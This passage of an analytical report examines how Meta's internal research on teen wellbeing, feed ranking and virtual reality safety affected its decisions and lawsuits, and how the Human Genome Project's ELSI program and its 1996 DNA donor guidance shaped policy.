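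The correction about the third is sound. But Facebook also wrote in its notes that the sample was not representative and that the survey asked people to judge for themselves what had affected their feelings. If so, the survey can't show either that Instagram relieves sadness or that it damages body image. Even in a random sample of 150 girls, the margin of error on that third would be more than seven percentage points either way.

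For a second study, presented in October 2019, researchers surveyed 1,296 American and 1,309 British teenagers. They also ran focus groups with 40 teenagers, chosen because they were struggling with low mood, body image or similar problems. One slide reported that teenagers blamed Instagram for rising anxiety and depression, and that this reaction was "unprompted". But according to notes Facebook added later, the moderators' script included a question about how social media might make someone's mental health worse.

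The most alarming figures came from the survey, which asked teenagers whether they had experienced any of 12 feelings in the past month, including wanting to kill themselves, and then whether any of these had started on Instagram. A slide put the share who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram at 6 percent in the US and 13 percent in Britain. Those percentages covered only teenagers who said that at least one of the feelings had started on Instagram. In the whole survey of 2,605 teenagers, the company counted 16 who traced suicidal thoughts to Instagram, which is about 0.6 percent, though the company rounds it to 1 percent.

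Together, the two studies gave the company good reason to investigate, though neither showed that Instagram was harming teenagers. Its researchers continued, and by 2020 they had concluded that comparing themselves with others was more harmful to people on Instagram than on rival apps.

The researchers had ranked the problems so that product teams would know where to start. By the company's account, the teams responded with wellbeing guides, resources for people with body image problems and a separate way to report content about eating disorders. These changes did not alter the stream of attractive strangers that the girls were comparing themselves with. The notes don't record who chose the changes or what else the teams considered.

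The decision on "like" counts is better documented. Teenagers had told researchers that the counts made them anxious, so Instagram hid the counts in an experiment called Project Daisy. Overall wellbeing did not improve. According to the leaked documents, senior executives nevertheless recommended the change to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, because parents and the press would see it as a sign that the company cared. In May 2021 Instagram gave users the option to hide the counts.

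### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook added five reactions to its "like" button: love, haha, wow, sad and angry. The following year it made each of them worth five likes in the formula that ranks posts in users' feeds. Facebook reasoned that choosing a reaction takes an extra step and so suggests that the post made a stronger impression (Nieman Lab, 2021).

Facebook staff saw almost immediately that giving the angry emoji extra weight could do harm. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes an employee who warned in 2017 that feeds could end up with a "higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" and more spam and clickbait. A colleague replied that this was possible.

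It took three years to remove the weight. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reconstructed the steps for the Washington Post from Haugen's documents:

- In 2018 Facebook cut the value of every reaction from five likes to four.
- By 2019 its data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. Staff proposed cutting the value of the reactions that turned up most on such posts. Senior managers would have had to accept that some emotions should count for more than others, and at the last minute they decided against it. Staff raised the idea again later that year and failed again.
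- In 2020 further research found that people disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. Facebook reduced all the reactions to one and a half likes. In September it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two.

Afterwards, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were just as active on Facebook as before.

This is one of the clearest cases of research changing a technical decision at any company. The research changed a number in a ranking formula, and we know the earlier value. Managers had twice refused to change it, so without the research it probably would have stayed the same for longer. The value for "angry" was still zero in October 2021. The published documents leave out most employees' names, so it is harder to say which managers refused, or how to divide the credit between social scientists and data scientists.

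Facebook's managers had known since 2019 that angry reactions were associated with misinformation, but they agreed to act only after learning that users disliked the reactions too, which gave the company a commercial reason. The managers who had refused earlier were protecting the company from a loss that never came, though this became clear only afterwards. A small trial in 2017 might have shown them that the change would do the company no harm.

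### People who stopped using Facebook

In 2020 Meta's scientists and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people gave up Facebook, in a project code-named Mercury. An experiment might establish whether Facebook made people unhappy, which opinion surveys could not. Lawyers for school districts suing Meta described the project in a court filing, and Reuters reported the details in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), people who stayed off Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

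Meta then ended the work. According to the filing, it said internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. Its spokesman Andy Stone, quoted by LegalReader, gave a more technical reason. He said the study, a pilot for a larger project, was meant to get around expectation effects but failed to, so the company went no further.

Expectation effects are a serious problem here, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so. Those who have read that it is bad for them will expect to feel better without it, and may report that they do. Years of bad press would create this expectation, so the lawyers and the spokesman may well be describing the same reason.

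It's less clear that this was a reason to stop. Meta could have compared people who thought Facebook was harmful with people who didn't. It could also have changed the feed without telling users, as it does in ordinary A/B tests, and later asked them how they felt. It had reason to be nervous about that method, because it had caused an outcry in 2014 by publishing an experiment that secretly altered the emotional content of people's feeds. Still, a company that wanted the answer would probably have tried again.

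Some employees thought the study had already answered the question. One wrote that it "does show causal impact on social comparison". In Insurance Journal's version of the Reuters story, a staff member insisted on this privately. In The Express Tribune's (2025) version, staff assured Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. The difference affects how high in the company we can say the finding went. Neither version names the person who ended the project. As far as we know, nobody had yet proposed changing the product, so the decision was only whether to find out more.

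### Children in virtual reality

In September 2025, two former Meta researchers in a group of six whistleblowers testified to a US Senate subcommittee and accused the company of preventing studies from the start. Cayce Savage, a UX researcher with a graduate degree in experimental psychology, had led research on young people's safety in virtual reality. According to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*, she testified that the company explicitly told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Jason Sattizahn recalled an order to delete evidence that people were soliciting children in Germany. Both described lawyers monitoring researchers' work.

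*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) accuses Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to its users. *Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) says the company was uninterested in listening to them.

Meta called the claims nonsense and said they rested on selectively leaked documents. It said it had never had a blanket ban on research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on issues including youth safety.

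Both sides could be partly right, because a company can approve 180 studies and still forbid one that counts how many children have been approached by strangers. Meta's figure doesn't rebut Savage's complaint that she was not allowed to ask a particular question. Sattizahn's story about Germany is specific enough for an investigator with access to the files to check. Until someone does, it remains an allegation, though he made it in Senate testimony.

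### Why a company might prefer not to ask

The whistleblowers also alleged that Meta's lawyers were "trying to establish plausible deniability", in a statement quoted by The Federalist's *Meta Muzzled Child Safety Findings On Virtual Reality Platforms, Researchers Tell Congress* (2025). A company can deny knowing about a harm much more easily if nobody has written it down.

In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents before the trial, in a stage called discovery. Someone who accuses a company of deceiving the public must prove what the company knew, and an internal study is strong evidence of that. The privacy group EPIC (not the ethnography conference) reports that the US states relied heavily on Meta's own research when they sued the company. In announcing the settlement, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said that this research "confirmed the platforms were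 addictive and harmful", according to News From The States. The 2019 surveys could not show that, but a company can't count on a jury to see this when the slide is headed "We make body image issues worse".

The suits have become expensive. In March 2026, in the first trial over claims that social media companies designed their products to be addictive, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July. In August, CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M* (2026) reported that a court had ordered Meta to pay that amount over harm to young people. Later that month, Meta settled with nearly every state for a total of up to $18 billion. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, note that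 the settlement came less than ten days into a federal trial due to run through October, and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing.

As of October 30, Meta had also settled with both teenagers in the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant, as Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports. Thousands of suits were still pending. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) expects the next federal case brought by a school district, Tucson's, in January 2027. (A New Mexico judge imposed a far larger penalty in October, $25 billion, but that case concerned privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal.)

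A manager at such a company might be asked to approve a study of whether an app harms children. A finding of no harm would give the company a little reassurance, but a finding of harm would force it to either change something that may be making money or keep a document that a jury may one day read. The manager can avoid that choice by rejecting the study. The temptation to do so is strongest when the harm would be expensive to fix, because a company has good reason to look for problems it can fix cheaply.

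Children's privacy law adds another incentive. In the US, a company that runs a service for the general public takes on special duties once it actually knows that a user is under 13. A researcher who counts the children in a virtual reality game could therefore create legal duties for the company.

A jury can find a company negligent for failing to look for a danger that a reasonable company would have looked for, even if it didn't know about the danger. Parents' complaints can also show what the company knew. But it is much harder to present a jury with a study that was never done than with a slide showing what the company's researchers found.

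There is some evidence that Meta thought this way. According to the whistleblowers' documents, it changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. It suggested that researchers involve lawyers, so that attorney–client privilege would protect their communications, and that they avoid words like "illegal" when writing up findings. A cautious legal department might give the same advice at a company with nothing to hide, but vaguer reports are less useful to the engineers who are supposed to act on them. Project Mercury ended before Haugen came forward, so fear of another leak can't explain why it ended.

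The penalties may be a weaker deterrent than their size suggests. Meta has guaranteed about $12.7 billion of the states' settlement, payable over ten years. Its revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Newsday, 2026), so the guaranteed payments average about 0.6 percent of that revenue per year. A company could easily pay that and keep its researchers. But the lawyer who reviews a proposed study has the job of preventing lawsuits, and probably won't weigh the cost of one against the company's revenue.

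### What disclosure changed

The argument against keeping internal findings confidential, even if leaks and lawsuits discourage research, is that confidential advice had often failed. Instagram was planning a version for children when the Journal published its stories. The backlash forced the company to pause that work, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*, and the company soon released the research too.

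The settlement with the states changes how the products work far more than the wellbeing guides did. According to Reuters' *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026), Meta will by default limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined and block their access between midnight and 6 a.m. It must also silence notifications during school hours and offer a feed that is not personalised. If Meta's main rivals accept similar terms, the limits become stricter and Meta pays about $5 billion more.

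Meta presents the agreement as a continuation of its own efforts. James Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, quoted by Bansal and Hendrix, attributes it to the evidence emerging at the trial, a bill pending in California and the prospect of a large payout. His explanation is more convincing because Meta had years to make these changes voluntarily. The researchers deserve some of the credit, since the states built their case partly on internal studies. But Meta acted on those studies only under legal and legislative pressure, about seven years after the first slides.

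Outside pressure may not produce the changes that the research supports. The settlement requires Meta to hide likes from teenagers by default, including on other people's posts. In Project Daisy, company researchers had found that hiding likes did not improve wellbeing. The states may have had other evidence, and a default setting could have different effects from the experiment. But attorneys general have reason to prefer changes that parents can see, as Meta's executives did in 2020.

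Genuine leaked documents can still give a distorted picture. The Washington Post's headline was about anger, but Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* points out that Facebook had given all five new reactions the same extra weight. The Cato Institute adds that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" had far more effect on what rose in the feed. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook set out to promote rage, but it doesn't refute the data scientists' finding, because a reaction that is rare overall can still be common on the worst posts.

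Facebook's slides are particularly easy to misread because its researchers usually presented them in person to colleagues who knew how the study worked, and left the qualifications for the discussion. The company's annotations restore some of the missing context, but Facebook wrote them two years later while preparing for a Senate hearing, and they nearly always make the findings look less serious.

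The choice of documents matters even more. Haugen was looking for evidence that Facebook had ignored harm, and so are lawyers who sue it. Neither has much reason to copy papers from a study that led a team to quietly fix a problem within a week. The public record therefore probably makes Meta's researchers look less influential than they were. For example, if Haugen's papers had stopped at the end of 2019, they would suggest that managers heard the evidence about the angry reaction and refused to act.

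## How was social research built into the Human Genome Project, and who controlled it?

The social researchers of the Human Genome Project had their own share of its budget and could publish what they liked, including criticism of the project. This gave them much better protection than researchers had at Meta, where managers could end a study they disliked because they paid for it and owned the results. But no official had to act on what the project's social researchers found, and the people running the project could dismiss at will the one group that tried to turn findings into policy.

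### A reporter's question

Watson seems to have improvised the Human Genome Project's funding for social research. At a press conference in October 1988, he answered a reporter's question by promising that 3 to 5 percent of the new project's budget would pay for studies of its effects on society. Juengst recalls that the congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised and sceptical as the biologists were, contrary to the common assumption that Congress imposed the arrangement. Two official planning studies had already warned of genetic discrimination and commercial pressure, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for research on these problems.

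Some of Watson's colleagues disliked the idea. At a 1990 briefing for the heads of the NIH's institutes, a senior official asked why he wanted to subsidise "the vacuous pronunciamentos of self-styled 'ethicists'". Watson replied that the public was already worried. The official asked why he would want to amplify and publicise those worries.

Under pressure, the Department of Energy also agreed to fund social research. At a Senate hearing in 1989, Al Gore challenged one of its officials because the department had set aside no money for it. While the department hesitated, Watson warned it that Congress "will chop your head off". It committed 3 percent of its genome research budget. The NIH also began at 3 percent and reached 5 percent in 1991, and a 1993 act of Congress made 5 percent the minimum for the NIH.

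The NIH spent $1.57 million on the ELSI program in 1990, and the program's budget grew quickly. According to NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000), the NIH had spent more than $58 million by the end of fiscal year 1999 and the Department of Energy about $18.2 million. The NIH had supported more than 190 research and education projects, and the department more than 95. No earlier American science project had set aside part of its budget for this purpose.

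Watson's reasons were partly practical. People would have less cause to oppose genetic research if society protected them from the misuse of genetic information. Juengst, who helped him explain the program, calls this enlightened self-interest at its crassest. The program also started from the assumption that mapping the genome was worth doing. It would fund research on how scientists should proceed, but not on whether the money would be better spent elsewhere. George Annas and Sherman Elias, two early grantees, accepted this limit because they thought the project was the wrong funder for a study of its own priority. When the genome researcher Eric Lander was asked at a workshop whether the project would distort molecular biology, he answered that it was much more likely to distort bioethics.

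### Seven advisers

Outside experts judged the grant applications. For each round, NIH staff assembled panels that might include lawyers, theologians, psychologists and geneticists, and the genome institute's advisory council then reviewed the panels' choices. Juengst mentions only one case of political interference with this process, when the NIH cancelled a conference grant that peer reviewers had approved. The NIH restored the grant after a national controversy.

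The Working Group had much less protection. Its chair, Nancy Wexler, was a clinical psychologist who also headed a foundation for research on hereditary disease. The other six original members came from genetics, law and ethics. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, explains that these six were technically temporary consultants whom the director of the genome institute could dismiss. Under the federal law on advisory committees, the group did not exist between meetings. However, Watson insisted on appointing Jonathan Beckwith, a molecular biologist sceptical of the genome project, which suggests he did not want only supporters.

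Hanna, a science policy consultant, thought too few kinds of people were involved. The first grants gave nearly $900,000 to eight investigators, all white men at universities or science policy organisations, for projects with titles such as "Ethical and Legal Implications of Genetic Testing". Later awards were more varied. One grantee received $260,991 to study theological questions about the genome, and another received $206,104 to study heredity in American popular culture. The Working Group had no member from the insurance industry when it took up health insurance, and none from a disability group when it took up disability law, although it invited such people to meetings.

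The group was originally meant mainly to advise on research. But the genome project's first five-year plan also included a promise to "develop initial policy options", and Representative David Obey pressed Watson for practical results. In 1990 Watson urged the group to be "proactive". The group chose its four priority areas and started working on policy, though it had no research staff of its own.

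### From a finding to a decision

Hanna argued that the program's basic flaw was that it had "no authority to affect policy" and no clear way of getting its information to people who had that authority. The House Committee on Government Operations had reached much the same conclusion in April 1992. It found that the program was well suited to supporting academic research, but that there was no process for using that research to make policy recommendations. The committee wanted an independent commission to make them.

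At a hearing in 1991, Representative Bob Wise asked the director of the NIH, Bernadine Healy, what would happen if one of the program's papers contained a good idea for a law. She said that anyone could read the reports, including members of Congress, but a formal proposal would go to an assistant secretary and the secretary of health, then perhaps to the White House through its budget office. As far as she knew, no recommendation had yet gone through this process. One grantee hoped to reach "a general audience of intelligent readers".

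Congress had given an earlier body a more reliable way to influence policy. When it set up a national commission on research with human subjects in 1974, it required the health secretary to carry out the commission's recommendations or explain why not. Nobody was required to respond to the ELSI program's work in this way. In its review of the program's first five years, NHGRI acknowledged that it would need help from regulators and legislators to turn the program's work into effective policies and laws.

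The program was also slow. Researchers had found the gene for cystic fibrosis, a lethal inherited disease, and laboratories could test whether healthy people carried a faulty copy. Many experts feared that mass testing would cause stigma and confusion, as earlier screening for sickle-cell trait had. The Working Group held a workshop in September 1990 and asked for pilot studies. The genome institute invited applications in April 1991 and awarded $1 million to eight clinical research institutions late that year. Work began in 1992. That August, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that carrier testing was quickly entering ordinary practice. By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper and could detect at least 90 percent of carriers, and much of the debate was over. The grantees were still comparing their results when Juengst wrote his account, published in 1996.

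But even Hanna credited these pilot studies with changing clinical research. Earlier trials of new tests had concentrated on safety and accuracy, while these also measured the psychological effects of the results. The National Cancer Institute then added similar criteria to its guidelines for studying a genetic marker of cancer risk. This change comes close to passing the four-question test because an engineer or doctor could find it in a protocol, but it concerns how doctors test patients rather than how scientists map genes.

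### The patent dispute

The official planning studies had listed commercialisation among their chief concerns, and the program included intellectual property in its grant topics, but the Working Group left patents out of its priorities. Robert Cook-Deegan, a member, told Hanna that the group believed other staff at the genome institute were handling commercial questions. Other members said a more varied group might have noticed the gap. Hanna found only one grant that dealt directly with the project's effects on science itself. It provided $100,000 in 1992 for a study of relations between universities and industry.

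The NIH had applied for patents on fragments of genes whose function nobody yet knew. Watson opposed this and clashed directly with Healy. The dispute contributed to his resignation in 1992, as did questions about conflicts of interest among genome officials and researchers. Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study gene patents, and the White House gave the question to its own committee. Hanna calls the issue the genome project's first policy consequence, yet the program set up to anticipate such problems had very little to offer.

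A report from the Working Group might not have changed much, since Healy was Watson's superior and the group's members depended on Watson. But it would have given Healy, Watson and Congress an analysis by people outside the quarrel. The group was also mistaken about who was handling the subject, because the advisers did not know what the rest of the institute was doing. This suggests that the lack of a route to policymakers wasn't the only problem.

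### Juengst's defence

Juengst found the complaint that the program lacked routes to decision-makers "quite mysterious". He argued that different decisions call for different ways of reaching the people who make them. To persuade doctors, the program could pay for clinical studies, which doctors respect. To reach the government, it could summarise research in a readable report or talk to someone. Wexler briefed Hillary Clinton, who was leading the White House's work on health reform, between courses at an awards dinner. Juengst called the arrangement an "un-commission", a network of scholars who could take up whatever problem arose and work on it for years.

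His best example concerns research on families with inherited diseases. Federal rules did not say whether researchers could use one relative to recruit others, or disguise a family tree before publishing it. Scientists and members of patient groups raised these questions at one of the program's conferences in February 1991. At a second meeting in 1992, participants learned that research teams had each worked out their own answers, which often conflicted. That October, the genome institute and the NIH office responsible for protecting research subjects brought together geneticists, grantees and ethicists. Within about a year, their advice became a chapter in the guidebook sent to every research ethics board in the country. An alliance of patient groups then turned the chapter into a brochure of questions for families to ask, and distributed it to about 200 organisations.

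In this case a finding led to a decision, even though the Working Group had never listed the subject as a priority. This happened because a federal office already had authority over the rules, wanted advice and had somewhere to publish it. Gene patents were different because the leaders of the NIH disagreed about them. The un-commission could do a lot to help officials who wanted an answer, but it had little influence over those who didn't.

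A commission would not necessarily have done better. Congress created its own bioethics committee in 1985, but it collapsed in a dispute over abortion without issuing a report. Juengst also pointed out that commissions come and go as politics change, while university researchers can keep working as long as someone funds them. He was an insider, but his account gives enough names and dates for others to check much of it.

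### The end of the Working Group

Francis Collins, who succeeded Watson in 1993, shared some of the critics' impatience. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and felt responsible for the discrimination that women might face because of it. In December 1993 he argued that the Working Group should become more of a policymaking body. He paid for two professional staff from the budget for his new laboratories, and the group expanded to include clinicians, members of the public and more genome scientists. Juengst warned that this was a mistake because the group would raise expectations it could not meet.

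The group's mandate to make policy also made a conflict more likely, since it would sooner or later want a policy that its sponsor did not. Genome scientists were already complaining that the group had lost touch with their work. One said the group should "let Hillary pay for it" if it wanted to reform health care.

Behavioural genetics, the study of how genes influence traits such as intelligence, caused the most trouble. In 1994 Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which claimed that intelligence was at least 60 percent genetic. In *Emergence versus Reductionism in Science Publications*, Duster (2025) recalls that the Working Group asked the *American Journal of Human Genetics* to publish a critique of the claim. By his account, the editors refused because the book was about behavioural genetics and the genome project was about molecular genetics. The group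 replied that this distinction would soon break down. Duster, a sociologist who later briefly chaired the group, thinks events proved it right, but he is judging his own side of the argument thirty years later.

Lori Andrews, a law professor, replaced Wexler as chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, and in February Andrews resigned in protest. Dolan and colleagues report that she accused the genome institute of interfering with the group's budget and public statements. She also said Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without letting the group nominate or vote on the person. Collins denied that he had stopped anyone from expressing an opinion, but accepted that there had to be "some limits to its autonomy because it is not a free-standing commission".

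Duster took over temporarily and asked for the group to become independent of the genome institute. He also thought it absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on sequencing and 5 percent on the social consequences, and proposed an equal split, which was never likely. His request for independence addressed the underlying dispute, because the group's budget and legal existence depended on officials whose work it wanted to discuss in public.

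On April 30, 1996, Collins and Ari Patrinos, his counterpart at the Department of Energy, appointed a committee to evaluate the group. Its members included Maynard Olson, a leading genome scientist, and Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who wrote critical studies of the genome project. Juengst cites those studies as evidence of the program's openness. The committee did its own interviewing and drafting.

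The committee's report criticised both sides. The Working Group had tried to cover too much and neglected to give detailed advice on the research grants. The committee also recorded serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence, and about staff who had not shared essential information with the group. People disagreed strongly about how much the staff had withheld, and the committee did not try to settle the matter. It also described the absurd position of a task force on genetic testing that the group had set up. The task force was supposed to negotiate with government agencies and professional societies, but at the NIH it was a subcommittee of a subcommittee of an advisory council.

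The committee recommended splitting the work. A smaller group at the genome institute would evaluate research grants, and the NIH would coordinate discussion of research ethics among its institutes. A new committee in the health secretary's office would take over public policy. The remaining members of the Working Group resigned in expectation of the change, and by 1997 the group no longer existed.

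### Silenced, or moved somewhere better?

Andrews later described these events as an attempt to limit the group's independence. The timing supports her, since Collins helped commission the review about two months after she publicly accused him of interference. The genome institute had also opened its own policy office in 1995, before the dispute became public, and an internal bioethics office in 1996. After the group ended, the institute's advisers on ELSI mostly analysed grants and suggested research priorities, and none had the Working Group's freedom to set up task forces on public policy.

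On a more suspicious account, the program was never meant to work. Andrews reported that Watson told a meeting on genetics policy that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done", preferably led by Shirley Temple Black, the former child film star. Dolan and colleagues cite Andrews's 1999 book for the remark, along with Annas's *Adventures with Lori Andrews* (2003). Andrews's report is good evidence that people in the field doubted Watson's motives, but weaker evidence of what he intended in 1988. She had left the program in anger, and Watson could have been joking. He had also appointed a sceptic and pushed the group to do more about cystic fibrosis, and people who worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely believed in the program.

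The other interpretation is that the review moved policy work to people better placed to do it. An institute responsible for sequencing DNA is an odd place to write proposals on health insurance. In 1998 the health secretary set up an advisory committee on genetic testing, which was followed by a committee with a broader remit that lasted until 2011. The review committee also reported failings by Collins's staff and recommended a more independent body, which makes it less likely that he simply wanted to silence criticism.

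Both interpretations are probably right about different parts of the group's work. Questions about tests and insurance went to a committee closer to the officials who could act on them. But no later body was both part of the genome project and had a mandate to take public positions on where the science was leading. Dolan and colleagues add that few of the bodies that took over the policy work were truly independent of the NIH's priorities.

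The genome institute's later advisers accepted this separation between research and policy. They wrote in a 2003 white paper that the institute had "no mandate to oversee the development of policies". ELSI researchers would build up knowledge, and the institute's office for policy, communications and education would explain it to policymakers. The House committee had criticised much the same separation in 1992.

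### The claims about law

Apart from the rules for the project's DNA donors, the most important effects anyone claims for the program are changes in American law.

The best documented change concerns job applicants. In 1991 the Working Group asked the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was writing regulations for the new Americans with Disabilities Act, to protect people from discrimination based on their genes. The final regulations included none of the group's recommendations. Hanna, writing before the matter was settled, thought changes would be hard to achieve. But grantees kept up the argument for three years, and a Senate committee and the Justice Department joined in. By April 1995 the commission had accepted that the act covered genetic tests given to job applicants. Its earlier refusal shows that without this pressure it would have kept refusing, at least for a while.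 It's harder to say how much credit the program deserves, because Juengst describes the negotiations only briefly.

In a 1993 report, the Working Group's insurance task force, which included insurers and consumer groups, recommended that everyone have basic health coverage regardless of past, present or future health. The Clinton administration put the task force's recommendations into a health reform bill, which failed. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 then provided a small part of this protection by stopping health insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in someone who was not ill. The White House had taken up the task force's idea, but this does not show that Congress got it from the task force. The idea could have come from elsewhere, since Obey had raised the danger of discrimination by insurers in the project's early years and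 the insurance industry had its own task force on genetic testing.

The connection with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 is even looser. With Department of Energy funding, Annas and his colleagues had drafted a model genetic privacy law, which became a bill in Maryland in 1995. In a 2000 review, NHGRI credited their draft with directly affecting state legislation. But the federal act came eight years after that review, and Collins had campaigned for it. The act also departs from the insurance task force's advice by protecting genetic information in particular. The task force thought the distinction between genetic and other medical tests was becoming impossible to defend, and that policy should abandon it.

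The Working Group had left gene patents alone when it was advising the genome institute, but that issue came back too. According to Dolan and colleagues, ELSI research informed a report by the health secretary's advisory committee, and that report became part of the evidence in the case that Myriad Genetics lost at the Supreme Court in 2013. Many people gave the court arguments against gene patents, so one report can't explain the ruling by itself. Still, the research reached the court through the kind of higher-level committee that the 1996 review had recommended, which supports the view that moving the policy work made it more effective.

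Other assessors besides Juengst and Dolan's team also had ties to the program. The two agencies that funded it appointed the reviewers of 2000. The Institute of Medicine had carried out a study with the program's money but still published Hanna's criticism, which supports Juengst's claim that the grants did not buy silence. But funding can still lead honest people to judge results generously. In 2000, NHGRI's reviewers wrote that the program was beginning to have a "measurable" influence on policy and practice, even though they also wrote that it had no effective system for tracking what its grants had produced.

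### The program in 2026

The Department of Energy eventually closed its smaller program, but the NIH's continues. In 2021 it received $23 million, or 5.26 percent of the genome institute (NHGRI)'s budget for outside research. NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026) counts more than 600 projects in 35 years. Its *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026) proposed in May to renew the institute's calls for research with only minor changes. Projects could last up to five years and cover subjects ranging from the design of genomic research to people's beliefs about genomics.

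Funding for ELSI research has held up better than the genome institute's ability to publicize the results. By May 2026 the institute had lost its communications staff, could not update its website, and did not know whether it would keep one. Its outside advisers asked whether the NIH's advisory councils would get new members. They also urged the institute to tell researchers that it still valued ELSI work and had money for it. They suggested using professional societies' mailing lists, holding informal "office hours" and publishing the program's priorities in academic journals.

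## Did the ethics program change how the genome was sequenced?

Of the effects claimed for the ELSI program, the rules for DNA donors bear most directly on the science, because they governed whose genome the project would sequence. In 1996 the project's leaders decided, partly for ethical reasons, to replace nearly all the DNA their laboratories were about to sequence. Two years later, facing a commercial rival, they gave up an important part of that decision. The fullest account is Undark's *Haunting the Human Genome Project*, which draws on interviews and more than 100 emails, letters and other documents from the genome institute's archive.

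### Four donors

The human genome is about 3 billion chemical letters long. To read it, scientists first broke a person's DNA into fragments of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 letters. They typically put each fragment into a bacterium, which copied it as it reproduced. The collection of copied fragments is called a clone library. Laboratories around the world could receive the same library and work on different fragments at once. Each library normally came from one person, so the project's choice of libraries determined whose DNA it would publish.

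For years, genome scientists had told people that the genome would be a mosaic of DNA from many anonymous sources. A government scientist quoted in *Whose genome is it, anyway?* (1996), a news story in Science, admitted that "we chuckle as we explain" this. In 1996, as large-scale sequencing was about to begin, genome scientists discovered that the explanation was wrong. According to the National Research Council's *Handling Genetic Data in the Laboratory* (1998), almost all the DNA came from three men and one woman. The scientists knew who at least two of the four were, because those two worked at laboratories that supplied the DNA. At least two of the four had apparently never heard that their sequences would be public, and one of those had died.

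Some laboratories had also built libraries without informed consent or approval from an institutional review board, the local committee that oversees research on human subjects. Records that Undark reviewed suggest that one library came from the body of someone who had died by suicide at 19. Relatives had donated the body for research but had not specifically consented to its use in the genome project. Pieter de Jong, a leading expert in cloning DNA, had made four libraries from his own blood. He was rushing to apply for grants in 1993 and felt it would be wrong to ask his laboratory staff, so he and a visiting colleague each gave a sample.

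Shirley Tilghman, a Princeton biologist, explained how the donors could be harmed. If an insurance company found out whose DNA was in the public database, it could look up that person's disease genes and refuse to cover them.

### The guidance of August 1996

On August 17, 1996, Collins and Patrinos, who ran the project at the two agencies, approved the *NCHGR-DOE Guidance on Human Subjects Issues in Large-Scale DNA Sequencing*. It contained four main rules:

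- The first complete human sequence should come from several people.
- Confidentiality should work in both directions. Scientists should not know who the donors were, and donors should not be able to confirm that the project had used their DNA. A laboratory could achieve this by collecting blood from five to ten volunteers and picking one sample blindly.
- Anyone building a library needed informed consent and a review board's approval, and should not recruit laboratory staff as donors.
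- Laboratories should start on new libraries immediately, so that the old ones would contribute only small amounts.

Collins and Patrinos reasoned that donors would be easier to identify if there were only a few, and that outsiders would have less reason to look for them if the sequence was pieced together from different people's DNA. Any two people share about 99.9 percent of their DNA, so according to the guidance, there was also "no scientific reason" to take the entire first sequence from one individual.

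The leaders were protecting the project as well as the donors. In June 1996 someone, apparently the Caltech scientist Melvin Simon, warned in an email that donors might keep property rights in their DNA whatever they signed. A patchwork of different donors' DNA would make such rights very hard to claim. Robert Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centers, recalls worrying that a donor who went to the press would become a major distraction.

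Whatever the motives, this was a technical decision, and without it the project would clearly have used the old libraries. Researchers had spent years preparing them, and replacing them would be slow and expensive. Tilghman, who served on the council that made the choice, called it "painful".

The ELSI program's contribution is much harder to establish. Only Collins and Patrinos approved the guidance, which doesn't mention the ELSI Working Group. A timeline in a U.S. Department of Energy program report (1997) lists the Working Group's guidelines on informed consent for large-scale sequencing and then, as a separate document, the agencies' own guidance, both under 1996. The agencies may have borrowed from the Working Group's guidelines, but there is no evidence of which rules, if any, they took. Human Genome News' *ELSI Working Group Under Review* (1996) says only that the group "commented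 on" informed consent and privacy.

Collins and Patrinos also had other advisers. Tilghman's council was probably the one that advised the NIH's genome institute. NHGRI's *National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research Summary of Meeting* (1996) shows that the legal scholars Anita Allen and Ellen Wright Clayton attended the council's May meeting, so the council could have noticed the consent problem without the Working Group's help.

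The guidance does contain one trace of the ELSI program. It quotes the federal guidebook for research ethics boards on the unknown risks of genetic research, and the program's meetings in 1991 and 1992 had led to a chapter in that guidebook on research with families. But the quoted passage only warns that some questions have no clear answer, and none of the four rules follows from it.

Most likely, the program had made genome officials more alert to consent and privacy, and the agency heads then acted because they had found a problem that could embarrass them. The Working Group could not lead because it had just lost its chair and was under review. There is even less evidence that social scientists influenced the guidance, since Duster, the sociologist who was temporary chair, has no known connection with it.

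### Twenty volunteers in Buffalo

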